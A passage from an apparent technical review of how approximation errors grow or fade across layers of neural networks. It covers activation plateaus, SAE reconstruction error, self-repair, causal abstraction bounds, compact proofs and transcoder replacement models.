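Plateaus can end abruptly, however. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, blended the two activations at that position in small steps from the first to the second, and ran each blend through the rest of GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's for many steps, then suddenly switched to the second's. For others, it changed steadily.

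Where plateaus appeared, each further layer flattened them and sharpened the boundary between them. The plateaus vanished when the researchers froze the outputs of the MLP blocks, but freezing the attention blocks made little difference. The MLP blocks were much less sensitive to their input on a plateau than at a boundary.

A simple function shows how one network can both remove and enlarge errors. Suppose every layer applies $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ to a number between 0 and 1. Values below one half move toward 0 and values above it move toward 1. The table follows an initial error of 0.1 from two starting points:

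| Layers | Error when the true value starts at 0 and the substitute's at 0.1 | Error when the true value starts at 0.55 and the substitute's at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.47 |
| 7 | below 0.001 | 0.97 |

Depth removes the error in one case and reverses the answer in the other, so a single gain for the whole network would describe neither. Measuring the gain at one activation also doesn't show how far that activation is from the boundary. *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stable regions appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network's MLP blocks act as a single linear function.

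### Errors along features

The network absorbs some directions of error less well than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared disturbances along likely feature directions with disturbances along mixtures of them. They got most of these directions from matched prompts. For example, subtracting the average activation for sentences like "She ran home" from that for sentences like "He ran home" gives a direction for gender. In their model of the response, a disturbance with parts $a$ and $b$ along two directions leaves the plateau when

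$$\left(\frac{a}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{a_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If $p = 2$, mixtures get no special treatment. If $p$ is larger, a mixture has to be longer than a disturbance along a single feature to have the same effect.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts, 2.19 for the most active SAE features and 2.02 for random directions. Directions from matched prompts also gave values above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5% longer than a single-feature disturbance. If the formula also holds for mixtures of 100 features, such a mixture would need to be about 35% longer.

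A substitute that omits one feature makes an error exactly along that feature's direction, so the network will absorb the error somewhat less well than diffuse noise of the same size. The true features may be more sensitive than these figures suggest. In a toy model with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

### Why SAE errors aren't random noise

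The effect of an SAE's reconstruction error depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities much more, and Gurnee called this behaviour pathological.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with a better baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which fully random directions don't reflect. The new baseline is the difference between two randomly generated activations, both drawn to match the variation in real activations. The original result held against fully random directions, but the new baseline's effects were generally much closer to those of SAE errors. At layer 6 the effects were almost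 the same, though the difference varied considerably between layers.

The recheck therefore explains most of the puzzle. SAE errors do about as much damage as other errors in the directions where real activity varies, but this is still more than fully random noise does. An experiment that uses fully random noise to estimate $g$ will therefore underestimate the damage from an SAE's errors.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier test that compared directions toward another real activation with directions toward a random one. Both directions partly subtracted the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in that part of the 2024 report. The flaw doesn't affect the plateaus, which came from a different comparison.

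SAE errors are also partly systematic. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. If SAEs at different layers also make related errors, the rule for independent errors gives too low a total. For $n$ errors of equal size $e$ whose directions have an average cosine of $\rho$, the total at a gain of 1 is

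$$e\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 errors of 5%, an average cosine of only 0.1 raises the total from 22% to 38%.

A reconstruction may also lack the plateau that protects a real activation from small errors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features had no plateaus like those around real activations. These were new combinations of features, not reconstructions of particular activations, so the result only suggests that reconstructions might have the same problem. If a substitute's activations do lie off the plateaus, the gain measured around real activations is the wrong one to use in the bound.

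### Why a network might suppress noise

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect error correction. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call a set of features linearly represented with interference $\varepsilon$ if some fixed direction $r_k$ reads each feature $f_k$ to within $\varepsilon$ on every input:

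$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

In this formula, $a(x)$ is the layer's activity on input $x$, and $f_k(x)$ is 0 or 1.

The "cat head" feature in the toy network shows how interference can grow. Its rule is $\max(0, \text{fur} + \text{ear} - 1)$. If "fur" and "pointed ear" are both 1.05 instead of 1, "cat head" is 1.10 instead of 1, so the error doubles. Five layers of such rules could turn an error of 0.05 into one of 1.6, even if no layer added new interference.

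Because the features are either on or off, a network can round their values between steps, for instance by setting readings below one quarter to 0 and readings above three quarters to 1. Hänni and colleagues proved that a single MLP layer with fewer neurons than features can similarly reduce interference by a large factor, provided the incoming interference is small enough. Error in their construction can grow exponentially without such layers. When one follows every computing step, a network of width $d$ can carry out sparse logical computations on roughly $d^{1.5}$ features for any number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of features.

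Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reach a similar conclusion about their own construction, which removes noise between layers so that noise doesn't limit depth. They can also check each layer for correctness and redo it if it fails, which ordinary training doesn't do.

The theory shows that a deep network can suppress noise, but it does not show that trained networks do. Hänni and colleagues assume that only a few features are active at once and that each is either on or off. A continuous feature is harder to protect, because a reading of 0.43 could be the correct value or 0.40 plus interference, and rounding cannot separate the two cases.

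Even small trained networks don't always compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over a task in which a network of width 50 must compute 100 features. One team argued that the usual training mostly produces a shortcut, and another found that training with a different error measure produces real computation in superposition.

This theory predicts plateaus, but they have other possible explanations. In a reply to Heimersheim and Mendel's report, one researcher argued that similar results should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus might reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to move unusual activations back toward the usual ones. For the error bound, the fact that small disturbances fade matters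 more than the reason.

### How later layers repair and undo earlier ones

Later layers can also make up for much larger disturbances. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention block's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later block raised or lowered the score of the model's original top answer.

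A later attention block often compensated for the loss by raising the answer's score more than before, and MLP blocks that normally lowered the score compensated by lowering it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the source of such backups, therefore can't be the only cause.

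*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through any later block. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better after a head was removed. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head often reduces the size of the residual stream, so dividing by that size enlarges everything that remains. This raises the score without restoring anything the head contributed.

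Many models can even work without a whole layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. But removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia models. A network with the same gain at every layer would not show this pattern.

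Layers also partly cancel each other's updates without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, updates from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. When the team doubled one layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

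The team's analysis also gives a rough estimate of the gain. If the next layer responds to a small disturbance along a direction $v$ by adding $\lambda v$, the disturbance becomes $(1 + \lambda)v$, so its gain is $|1 + \lambda|$. For pairs of layers that oppose each other in Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues looked at the 50 directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, which account for somewhat over 15% of the variance in what it wrote. The values of $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5, giving gains of 0 and 1.5. In pairs without this opposition, they clustered around 0, which leaves a disturbance unchanged.

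The same layer can therefore erase an error in one direction and enlarge an error in another by half. A gain of 0 may not mean that the error is gone, because the calculation covers only the response along the original direction, and the layer may also redirect part of the error.

This kind of correction can't be the general cause of plateaus, because Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in the GPT-2 model family, where Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction.

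### How repair helps and hides errors in an explanation

If a substitute gets one layer slightly wrong and the real network computes the rest, the later layers may correct the error by bringing the activity back to where it would have been. A layer-by-layer explanation can therefore give the right output without reproducing every detail.

A small change in the output can hide a mistake in an explanation. Suppose the explanation omits an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the score. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, because other components change their behavior and make up the remaining 0.3. Someone who looks only at the output will therefore underestimate the head's role. An explanation that credits the other components with the result describes the damaged network, not the original.

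Repair also depends on keeping the network's real later layers. If substitutes replace those layers, they must also reproduce the correction, so the loss measured with all layers replaced is a separate matter. Labels aren't part of the network's activity, so no layer can repair a wrong one. The 36% estimate for inherited labels therefore applies even where every numerical error fades.

Correction also makes labelling harder because a feature may be active only briefly. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might use the context to keep only one. The researchers did not test this idea directly.

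If they are right, an SAE trained on one layer can't distinguish the features that will last from those that the next layer is about to remove. A "thousand" feature could have an accurate label and still seem wrong on this number. Patrawala and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a language model judged over half of an SAE's active features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Features that are soon removed might partly explain this, but so could poor labels or a poor SAE.

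McGrath and colleagues note that some MLP blocks respond to what earlier blocks have computed, so their activity may have no clear meaning in terms of the input. For such a block, "lowers the score of the leading answer" could be a better label than any description of the input text.

### How many layers build on each other

The bound and the reliability estimate both treat a network as a single sequence in which every layer depends on the one before. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested how far this is true of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten maths word problems and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed.

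Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping a layer in the first half did. Skipping late layers only at earlier tokens barely changed the predictions for later tokens. The logit lens also began to approach the model's final prediction around the middle of the network. The layers in the second half therefore seem mostly to refine a prediction, largely independently of each other.

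The team also found no sign that harder problems, or questions with more reasoning steps, use more of the network's depth. In another experiment, they trained linear maps from the layers of a smaller Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar computation over more layers.

If so, counting layers overstates the number of steps that depend on each other. If each link is 95% reliable, a meaning has a 1.7% chance of surviving 80 dependent links but a 13% chance of surviving 40. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment did not count the steps. Even in the first half, some layers may work in parallel. However, a test on ten maths problems could miss a long computation that the model rarely uses.

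Smaller steps can also reduce numerical error. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream, a 5% error in that vector is 0.5% of the stream. Twenty such errors add up to at most 10% if the gain is 1 and the stream keeps its length. Doubling the number of layers need not increase the total if each layer's step and its substitute's error both halve. But if every substitute has a minimum error that doesn't shrink with the step, extra layers still add to the total.

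Late layers need as careful an explanation as early ones, even though fewer layers depend on them. An error in a late layer has fewer layers left to remove it before it reaches the output. The corrections Patrawala and colleagues measured are also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that later layers sharpen plateaus less.

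## What can be proved about chains of approximate descriptions

The error bound in the previous section compares one list of numbers with another. A layer-by-layer explanation also replaces thousands of numbers with a few named variables. Research on causal models offers guarantees for such replacements, including some under which errors merely add up. Each guarantee has conditions that a transformer can easily violate.

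### When a simple model describes a complex one

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each one depends on the others. The rules let us calculate what happens when someone forces a variable to take a certain value, which is an intervention. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if two procedures always agree:

- intervene in the detailed model, let it run, and translate the result into the simple model's variables
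- translate the intervention into the simple model's variables, intervene there, and let the simple model run

If $\tau$ is the translation, $M_i$ is the state of the detailed model after intervention $i$, and $S_{\tau(i)}$ is the state of the simple model after the translated intervention, the requirement is

$$\tau(M_i) = S_{\tau(i)}$$

One intervention in the simple model usually corresponds to many in the detailed one. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. Two diets can raise the total equally but affect the two kinds differently. A researcher who uses the total as a variable therefore has to specify which diets count as raising it. The same applies to a feature labeled "city names". Many activation vectors contain that feature, and an explanation may be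 right about the effects of some of them and wrong about others.

### Stacking descriptions and joining stages

There are two ways to chain approximate descriptions. Stacking describes the same computation in less and less detail, for example from neurons to SAE features and then to a few groups of features. Joining connects descriptions of successive parts of a computation, such as layers 1 to 10 and layers 11 to 20. A layer-by-layer explanation does both, since it simplifies every layer and then connects the results.

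Rischel and Weichwald proved that if the step from a model $M$ to a simpler model $M'$ has error $e$, and the step from $M'$ to a still simpler model $M''$ has error $e'$, then going directly from $M$ to $M''$ has error at most $e + e'$. The error of a step is the largest disagreement between the two procedures over all interventions in the simpler model.

The measure of disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two predicted distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcomes in common. The proof needs two properties of this distance: going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, and processing two distributions in the same way never increases the distance between them.

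The additive bound doesn't hold for every measure of error. In one example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence, and the second removes the other's. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is very common in machine learning, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52. With this measure, the combined error can be arbitrarily large even when both steps have tiny errors. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

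A small error can also come from a description with almost no content. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) simplify a model of smoking and lung cancer in two ways. Reducing it to smoking and a health index gives an error of 0.385 in their example. Reducing it to a single variable with one possible value gives an error of zero, because nothing is left to get wrong. A chain that labels every feature "text" would avoid error in the same way. Zennaro and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the detailed model's behaviour can be recovered from the simple one.

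### Two exact stages that don't join

Zennaro and colleagues also showed that no similar bound holds for joining. In their counterexample, $X$ affects $Y$, $Y$ affects $Z$, and $X$ also affects $Z$ directly. The simple model has the same three variables but lacks the direct link from $X$ to $Z$.

To see what goes wrong, suppose $X$ is a first-layer feature that is on for half of all inputs, $Y$ is a second-layer feature that copies $X$, and $Z$ is a third-layer feature that is on when $X$ and $Y$ differ.

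| Intervention | What happens in the network | What the simple model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| set $X$, observe $Y$ | $Y$ equals $X$ | $Y$ equals $X$ |
| set $Y$, observe $Z$ | $Z$ is on half the time | $Z$ is on half the time |
| set $X$, observe $Z$ | $Z$ is never on | $Z$ is on half the time |

Both stages have zero error. When a researcher sets $Y$, $X$ still varies with the input, so $Z$ is on half the time whatever the value of $Y$. But when the researcher sets $X$, $Y$ copies it, so the two never differ, and the joined description is wrong by a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.56.

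$X$ affects $Z$ directly, which violates the assumption that it acts only through $Y$. The test of the second stage sets $Y$ by hand, which breaks its connection to $X$ and creates a situation that never occurs when the two stages run together. Such direct links are normal in a transformer because of the residual stream.

Stages do join safely if the description at each boundary includes everything that later stages can use. For this case, Rischel and Weichwald proved another additive bound. If $g$ and $f$ are two successive stages and $\hat g$ and $\hat f$ are their descriptions, then

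$$d(f \circ g,\ \hat f \circ \hat g) \le d(f, \hat f) + d(g, \hat g)$$

where $f \circ g$ means running $g$ and then $f$. In a transformer, a complete boundary is the residual stream at every token position. A handful of labelled features leaves out a good deal of that.

The choice of distance also makes this bound hard to use on activations. The distance between two stages is the largest one over all possible inputs, including those that never occur in practice. The Jensen-Shannon distance also treats any two different exact values as completely different, even activations of 3.00 and 3.01. Rischel and Weichwald note that distances that reflect the size of a difference add up in this way only if no stage enlarges differences. In the numerical error bound, every layer would need a gain of at most 1.

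Tests on single features can fail in a related way. Zennaro and colleagues proved that a description can be exactly right about the effect of setting either of two variables alone and still be wrong about the effect of setting both. For example, if a feature is on when exactly one of two earlier features is on, and each of those is on half the time, setting either one alone appears to have no effect, but setting both determines the result. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since with ten variables there are 57,002 ways to choose one group to set and a separate group to observe.

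### Average errors and compatible interventions

A worst case over all interventions is a harsh standard, and it is also hard to estimate from samples. In July 2026, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, introduced the causal abstraction error, which averages disagreement over randomly chosen interventions. They proved that this average also adds up at most linearly when a detailed model $A$ is simplified to $B$ and then to $C$:

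$$\text{CAE}(A \to C) \le \text{CAE}(A \to B) + \text{CAE}(B \to C)$$

This holds for a suitable distance if the intervention distributions are compatible in two ways. First, translating the interventions that test the upper step down to model $B$ must give the same interventions, in the same proportions, as the test of the lower step. Second, translating from $C$ to $B$ and then to $A$ must give the same mixture of detailed interventions as translating directly from $C$ to $A$.

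Suppose model $B$ has a variable with ten values, and the step from $A$ to $B$ is completely wrong for one of them. A test that uses all ten equally often gives an average error of 0.1. But if every intervention in $C$ translates to that one value, the error from $A$ to $C$ can be 1, even if the step from $B$ to $C$ is perfect. The bound doesn't apply because the two tests used different mixtures of interventions.

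Researchers can meet the condition by choosing interventions uniformly at every level, provided each higher-level value covers equally many lower-level ones. Labels for language-model features are unlikely to be this regular, since "animal" covers far more activation patterns than "okapi". Researchers would then have to match the interventions deliberately, which studies that test different layers on different prompts don't do.

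Méloux and colleagues present this result as an advantage over the 2023 framework, which they say does not preserve valid abstractions under composition. But their proof concerns stacked descriptions, for which errors in the 2023 framework also add up. The counterexample still applies to joined stages.

Their way of testing helps expose missing links because it sets several variables at once and also disturbs variables that the explanation leaves out. Setting $X$ and $Y$ to different values in the example would have revealed the direct link. In one of their experiments, a hidden backup path affected the output only when the omitted variables were disturbed, so only the measures that disturbed those variables detected it.

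### Proofs that use an interpretation

Other researchers have studied how much a person can prove about a particular network by understanding it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

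The researchers found that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They then wrote computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on a network's accuracy.

Running a network on all of its roughly 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses an interpretation of the network to skip most of the inputs. Where the interpretation doesn't determine what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst case.

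| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores and the copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use a cheaper approximation of the attention scores | 31.6% | 2 million |

More detailed understanding of the network made much shorter proofs possible, but their guarantees were weaker. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the interpretation fitted the network better. The shortest proofs assume that attention scores follow one simple pattern, and they generally gave stronger guarantees for networks whose scores were closer to it. Even for the type of proof where this relationship was clearest, closeness to the pattern accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the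 strength of the guarantee.

Part of the loss comes from assuming the worst about each component separately. Suppose two components contribute 1 and 5 to a score in one situation, and 5 and 1 in another. Their sum is always 6. A proof that takes each component's minimum separately guarantees only 2, because it combines two situations that can't occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the shared part of the variation into one component before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

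The main obstacle was what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors." A network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product of these matrices with one simple pattern leaves only a small error. Replacing each matrix with its own simple pattern, and assuming that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, gave a bound on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and guaranteed nothing useful about accuracy.

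This happened in the attention scores of a one-layer network, and a deep network would have many more places where it could happen. But the actual error stayed small, so the proof's failure is not evidence that errors accumulate in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, an explanation could be accurate from input to output even if proving so would take a lot of computation.

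### Attempts to extend the proofs

*Compact Proofs* covered only a single layer and a simple task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects. A new interpretation of these networks gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier interpretations had. Proofs can therefore help researchers choose between two plausible-sounding explanations.

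Writing a proof by hand for every network would take too long, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, which describes all layers with a single list of features. The proof follows the numerical error bound, using the crosscoder's features as the substitute for each layer. The new error at a layer, $t_\ell$, is the difference between what the real layer computes from the crosscoder's reconstruction of its input and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the layer's output.

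A proof needs a way to bound $t_\ell$ for all inputs without much computation. The researchers did this for MLP blocks by treating each neuron as if only its strongest feature acted on it. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter language model, that feature accounts for only about 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. The rest counts as error, and the resulting bounds for the whole model are too weak to be useful.

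Training can reduce this part of the error. Penalizing the weaker contributions raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty and 10% without one. Training can therefore produce features that suit a proof, at least in a small model, though a stronger penalty made the full reconstruction worse.

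The study also measured how well the model performed with the crosscoder's reconstruction at different layers. On a scale where 1 means no harm and 0 means as much harm as removing the layer's features, the score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The tests treated each layer separately, so the drop isn't due to error accumulated along a chain. The later layers may be harder for this crosscoder to describe. The scale also depends on how much damage removing the features does, which can differ between layers.

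### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has since made such estimates a main part of its work. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the aim as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one kind of network. Their method, cumulant propagation, works through the layers without running any inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method works as follows:

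1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, whose distribution is known.
2. Calculate how the weights of the first layer change them.
3. Approximate how the activation function, such as ReLU, changes them, keeping cumulants only up to a chosen order $K$.
4. Repeat for each layer until the output.

For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The neurons in the next layer receive weighted sums of such outputs, so their average inputs are the same weighted sums of the average outputs. These inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve, so leaving out the higher cumulants introduces a new error at each layer.

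ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern as alternating between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the description from growing exponentially. A layer-by-layer explanation in words is similar when someone works out what several features do together and then gives the result a short label.

On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, at least when the activation functions are polynomials.

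Depth is still a problem for the method. The researchers conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the width, and $c_K$ depends only on $K$. With $K = 2$, going from 4 to 32 layers would raise this limit 64-fold, and the network would have to be eight times as wide to bring it back down. If the conjecture is right, errors do grow with depth in these networks, but polynomially and not exponentially as in a worst-case bound with a gain above 1.

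These networks have random weights, so their average output is much easier to estimate than that of trained networks. Training creates structure, and a method that treats neurons as nearly independent can go wrong where they depend on one another. One researcher at ARC hopes to detect this structure during training and use it in the estimates, but says that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The estimates also rely on a chain of many unproved assumptions. We would learn little about labels from even a good estimate of the average output, because it doesn't explain the network in words.

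### What later layers can and can't recover

Information theory provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on small errors. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how many bits one learns about $X$ by observing $Y$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that if an early layer gives a cat and a fox exactly the same state, no later layer can distinguish them. Standard language models lose almost no information this way, because their states at every layer almost surely determine the whole prompt.

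The inequality constrains the explanation itself more strongly. If fixed rules derive each layer's description of a prompt from the previous layer's description, no later description can contain more information about the prompt than an earlier one. For example, if the first labels don't distinguish cats from foxes, later labels can't recover the distinction. Independent labels don't have this limit because they draw on the network's activity again at each layer.

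Information can still become easier to read as it passes through a network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activity to predict the correct answer. The probes did not affect the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last.

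Part of this fall may come from how the researchers prepared the data. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel of an image layer to a single number, which removes most information about position in the picture. At the input, the probe therefore received only three numbers, one for each colour. Later layers have more channels and may depend less on position, so this reduction probably did less harm there.

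Probes can also become more accurate from layer to layer without the network having learned anything. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights. Better probe results in late layers therefore show that a linear classifier can read the answer more easily, but not that the features have clearer meanings or that the network uses what the probe reads.

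### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published the Telephone Theorem, a result about what happens to information over very long distances. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$ be a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. By the data-processing inequality, the information that $M_n$ contains about $M_0$ can't increase with $n$. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit.

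According to the Telephone Theorem, any information that survives in this limit is carried by quantities that pass essentially unchanged from each state to the next. In symbols, there are functions $f_n$ such that $f_n(M_n)$ contains all the remaining information about $M_0$, and $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) = f_n(M_n)$ with probability approaching 1.

For example, suppose a message contains two bits. Each player passes on the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 5% of the time. After 20 players, the second bit is right only about 56% of the time and carries only about 0.01 bits of information about the original. The first bit is still intact. If a deep network worked like this, a layer-by-layer explanation could concentrate on the few things the network preserves exactly.

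But real networks have a fixed number of layers, and the theorem gives no rate at which imperfectly copied information fades. If each layer miscopied a bit 0.1% of the time, the bit would still be right about 93% of the time after 80 layers. It would be neither lost nor perfectly preserved, so the theorem would not usefully apply to it.

Skip connections also restrict what can count as a state. The full residual stream at all token positions counts, because it must contain everything a later layer receives. The output of one MLP block, a list of SAE features, and the residual stream at a single position don't count, because information missing from them can reach later layers by another route and seem to reappear.

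Using the full state raises another problem in language models, because the conserved quantity can be the prompt itself. The theorem then gives no reason to prefer "this text is about a city" to any other description of the input. Even when a network discards information, the quantities it preserves may be complicated functions of its activity that no short label describes.

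## Replacing every layer with a readable substitute

Proofs and bounds describe what could go wrong in a chain of approximations, but researchers can also build such a chain and test it. They replace a trained network's MLP blocks with transcoders, run the modified network on the same inputs, and count how often its output matches the original's.

### How a replacement model runs

A replacement model built from a CLT keeps the original attention blocks but adds the CLT's predictions to the residual stream in place of the MLP blocks' outputs. During training, the CLT's encoder at layer 10, for example, reads the original network's stream. In the replacement model, it reads a stream that already contains errors from the substitutes at earlier layers, so the CLT may make larger errors than it did in training, and these change the input to layer 11. The attention blocks also receive the altered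 stream, so they may draw information from different tokens even though their weights are unchanged.

A small error can also switch a feature off. Ameisen and colleagues gave each feature an activation threshold, below which it stays at zero. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and its input should be 1.02, an error of −0.05 lowers the input to 0.97, so the feature's activation is 0 instead of 1.02 and the feature contributes nothing to later layers.

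### Results for two language models

The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When this CLT replaced the MLP blocks, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

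These errors may be larger than the reported figures suggest. CLT training minimizes squared error, and if the figures are squared errors too, the CLT's error vector in the 18-layer model is about a third as long as the activity vector it should reproduce ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$). For Haiku, it would be almost half as long.

The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy tokens. On some of the remaining prompts, a second token may be almost as likely as the first. If the original model gives "road" a probability of 40% and "street" 38%, a small numerical error can reverse their order. The test is lenient in other ways, because it keeps the original attention blocks and the top token can match even when the other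 probabilities differ.

The match rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than a set of separate transcoders, one for each layer. But larger CLTs seem to have narrower features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. Better numerical fidelity may therefore require many more labels, each covering fewer inputs.

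It also requires a lot of computation. The researchers estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

### The local replacement model

The full replacement model disagrees with the original too often to explain what the original did on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original network and record, at every layer and token, what the CLT fails to reproduce:

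$$\epsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^{\,\ell}$$

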